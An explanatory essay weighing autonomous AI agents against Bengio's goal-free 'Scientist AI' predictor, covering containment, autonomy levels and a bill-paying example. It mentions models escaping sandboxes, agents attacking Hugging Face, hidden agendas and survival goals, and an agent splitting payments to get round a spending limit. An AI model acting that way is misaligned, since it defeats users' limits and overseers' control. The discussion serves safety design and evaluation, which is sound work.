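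A program that sorts pictures illustrates this sense of "goal." If its developers train it only to give accurate probabilities that a picture shows a cat or a dog, it has no preference between the two answers. If they give dogs twice the weight of cats, it has a very simple preference.

Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an "inference machine" that averages over the theories to answer questions. A theory would get more weight if it were short and explained the data well, with the same penalty for length as in Orseau and colleagues' calculation. If a hidden agenda made a theory 10 bits longer, the theory would start with 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without the agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this makes hidden agendas unlikely but say the threat needs more research.

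Ordinary language models learn to write what people write, including people who lie or fear death. The Scientist AI's developers would therefore relabel the training data, so that "the boiler is safe" becomes "the landlord wrote that the boiler is safe". The system would have to estimate separately whether the boiler is safe, and it might explain the sentence partly by the landlord's wish to avoid a repair bill.

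Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of using a prediction never influence training. This is almost the reverse of Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because training would produce the same predictor even if people reacted differently to its predictions. The requirement is strict, since a company would break it by releasing several versions and keeping the one its customers liked best.

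A prediction can change the world even if the predictor has no goals. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a prediction that the bank would survive might also have come true. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which prediction the system should give. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The answer then doesn't depend on the prediction's own effects, but a saver deciding whether to withdraw her money wants to know what will happen once other customers have seen it.

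The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It argues that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in many answers at once. If harm required 20 wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of getting all 20 wrong would be 1 in 10^20. Real errors may not be independent, so the proof assumes that training doesn't make them occur together and that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Someone could turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and feeding back the result.

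So far the design exists mainly on paper. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the training data must achieve but offer no finished method for doing it. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026 LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. One experiment on LawZero's research page found that existing language models can detect and locate disturbances in their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. That may help researchers learn whether models can tell when they are in training, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI.

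LawZero first plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the risk of other AIs' actions and blocks the riskiest ones. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such predictions with independent checks, which seems wise while the predictor is unfinished. Using Scientist AI this way also makes it less of an alternative to agents, because a guardrail is useful only if somebody runs agents.

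### Why agents may win anyway

Gwern argues in a 2016 essay that people want results more than advice. For example, they want to reach their destination without driving, and good directions are only a substitute. A person who approves each step also slows the work down. If approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. Eventually the person may do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people once helped a great deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

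Gwern's more original argument is that agents also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a thermostat switches off, somewhere in a 32-degree range. She can narrow it down to 0.03 degrees in ten tests if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, but would need about two thousand if she picked temperatures at random. Gwern finds similar gains when a neural network chooses which part of its input to process, how long to keep computing, or which examples to train on. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in the human examples.

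Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety.

Most of the choices in Gwern's list happen inside a computer, and they needn't give a system any goal outside it. A program that picks its next training picture has no obvious reason to resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues use the same idea in Scientist AI, which would propose the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty most and leave people to carry them out. The argument is therefore strong against a system that learns only from whatever data it gets, but weaker against Scientist AI. Waiting for people to run the experiments would still slow Scientist AI down.

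Events have largely confirmed the commercial half. In February 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues wrote in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things by themselves. That May, Microsoft announced that Copilot could order groceries on the web, according to the company's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the labs' push for agents to business sense and what users want.

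The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, the passive kind of learning that Gwern expected to fall behind. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins have advanced biology without acting on anything. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and these models have sold well. Gwern later noted how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. This suggests that a model trained without taking actions can still behave like an agent, which is Bengio's reason for relabelling the data.

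### Limits on a working agent

Microsoft bases its principles for Windows on the assumption that attackers can compromise agents as they can any other software. An agent must never have more rights than the user it works for, and its rights should be specific and temporary. It should see credit card details only where the user has authorised this, such as on a particular website. Users should be able to review and approve a multi-step plan, then watch the agent carry it out. Besides the separate accounts, Microsoft wants a tamper-evident log of each agent's actions. A trusted source must also sign the agent, so that Windows can block it if it turns out to be malicious.

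Microsoft's principles set a goal that users approve all requests for their data and all actions, but the product is less strict. A user can give an agent permanent access to her folders, and Microsoft says only that Copilot "may request" further approval for sensitive steps.

Microsoft's execution containers are meant to let developers choose how firmly to separate an agent from the rest of the machine:

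- Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session. It is fast and suits coding agents.
- Session isolation gives the agent a separate desktop, clipboard and user account.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual computer with a boundary that the hardware helps to enforce, which makes it harder to escape.
- A Linux container does a similar job for agents built with Linux tools.
- A cloud PC puts the agent on a different machine, which its owner can throw away if an attacker takes it over.

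When Microsoft announced the containers in June 2026, it was still planning micro-VMs and Linux containers, and cloud PCs did not yet work with the same system. Microsoft said it was developing micro-VMs partly because models were getting better at escaping from sandboxes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been in supposedly isolated environments.

These limits work in different ways. Some restrict what the agent can reach, and others take decisions away from it.

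| Limit | What it restricts | Effect on planning and choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account and log | Nothing directly, but people can trace the agent's actions | None |
| Folder permissions, containers, cloud PC | What the agent can touch | Little: it plans as before, with fewer actions available |
| Rights that expire | How long the agent can act | Some: it can't carry out long plans without renewed permission |
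| Approval of the whole plan | Whether the agent may start | Some: if it must ask again before changing the plan, it can't adapt by itself |
| Approval of every action | Whether each step happens | Large: the agent proposes and a person decides |
| Fixed sequence of steps | Which steps exist | Largest: a developer has done the planning |

Bengio and colleagues would say that permissions and containers also reduce agency, because they count affordances as part of agency. Foster would disagree, since he treats authority as a relation between the agent and its user. The difference matters in practice because an agent in a container keeps whatever subgoals it had, and it has a reason to look for a way out if getting out would help with one of them. An agent has much less opportunity to form such a subgoal if a developer has fixed its steps.

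Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy and want to rule out the highest, at which a model writes and runs new code. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model can choose between two branches of a program. At the third, it can choose a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it can decide which steps to take and when to stop. At these four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting strangers. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that nobody foresaw.

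"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" collects statements about agents from companies, surveys and news reports, then examines how autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. It finds that some benefits, including efficiency, grow with autonomy, but it finds no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy. It also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

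The paper doesn't measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds, and its boundary for full autonomy is unclear. Its table puts any system that writes and runs code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents and many agents on Windows. But its text limits full autonomy to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, a coding agent in a container it can't escape is only semi-autonomous, and Microsoft's approach is compatible with the paper's.

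### Three ways to pay the bills

Suppose a household gets twelve bills a month, ten of them below €150. One system reads the bills and recommends what to pay, and the user makes the payments. A second prepares each payment and asks before sending it. A third pays bills of €150 or less without asking, up to a total of €600 a month, and asks about the rest. Suppose making a payment takes the user three minutes and approving one takes half a minute.

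| | Adviser | Agent that asks each time | Agent with a spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's time per month | 36 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| What the user gains | Full control of the account | Most of the saved time, and a check on every payment | Small bills get paid even when she is away |
| What the user loses | Time | Bills wait if she doesn't answer | The check on small payments |
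| What can still go wrong | She follows bad advice or mistypes a number | She approves a fake bill out of habit | Fake bills below the limit go through |
| Most it can pay without her approval | Nothing | Nothing | €600 a month |

On these figures, moving from an adviser to an agent saves half an hour a month, and letting the agent pay small bills without approval saves only five minutes more. Gwern's argument about speed has little force here, because a bill is usually due in days or weeks, but it would have much more in share trading.

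An invoice with a false account number could fool all three. The adviser might repeat the number to the user, who might trust it. A list of approved payees would stop this fraud more reliably than a limit on the amount, although the agent would have to ask whenever a new plumber sent a bill. An agent might also get around a limit on single payments. If a €280 bill arrived while the user was on holiday, the agent might split it into two payments of €140, though the monthly limit would still cap the damage.

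A Scientist AI could check the payments if LawZero succeeds in building one. In the 2026 design, the system compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. Suppose paying an invoice carries a 5% risk of harm, mostly from fraud, and leaving it unpaid carries a 1% risk, mostly from a cut-off service:

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −2.94 + 4.60 ≈ 1.65

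With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the payment. If the risk of paying were 2%, the difference would be about 0.70 and the payment would go through. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the threshold.

Many households pay regular bills by direct debit, which works more like a thermostat than an agent because the bank pays when a company the customer has authorised requests payment. For the electricity bill, that may be all the automation anyone needs. An agent becomes useful for irregular bills, such as one from a builder who charged for work he didn't finish.

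### What would decide between them

A field trial with households could test much of this. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to use an adviser, an agent that asks, or an agent with a limit for a year. With the volunteers' consent, they would also send occasional fake invoices and refund any money lost. They would record time spent, late fees and losses. If people who approve every payment catch most of the fakes in the first month but hardly any in the last, approval gives less protection than Microsoft's principles suggest. If the adviser's users lose at least as much money as the others, the extra half hour they spend each month brings them little benefit.

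Testing Gwern's claim about intelligence requires a different comparison. Researchers would give two systems the same computing power and starting data. One would learn by prediction alone, while the other could choose its training examples and act in an environment. If the second system had a large and growing lead on new scientific questions, that would support Gwern. The researchers would also need a third system that chooses its examples but never acts. If it did as well as the agent, choosing what to learn would explain the lead, and Bengio's approach could use the same method.

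The most informative test of Scientist AI would be whether it stays honest when a false answer would benefit it. Researchers could ask a finished predictor about the risks of actions that would help or harm it, such as giving it more computers or deleting it, and compare its estimates with the results of a simulation. An agent with a hidden goal of surviving might exaggerate the risk of deletion, while a predictor without goals should overestimate some risks and underestimate others. Scientist AI would also have to guard working agents without blocking too many harmless payments, such as electricity bills, because users would soon switch off a guardrail that blocked them too often.
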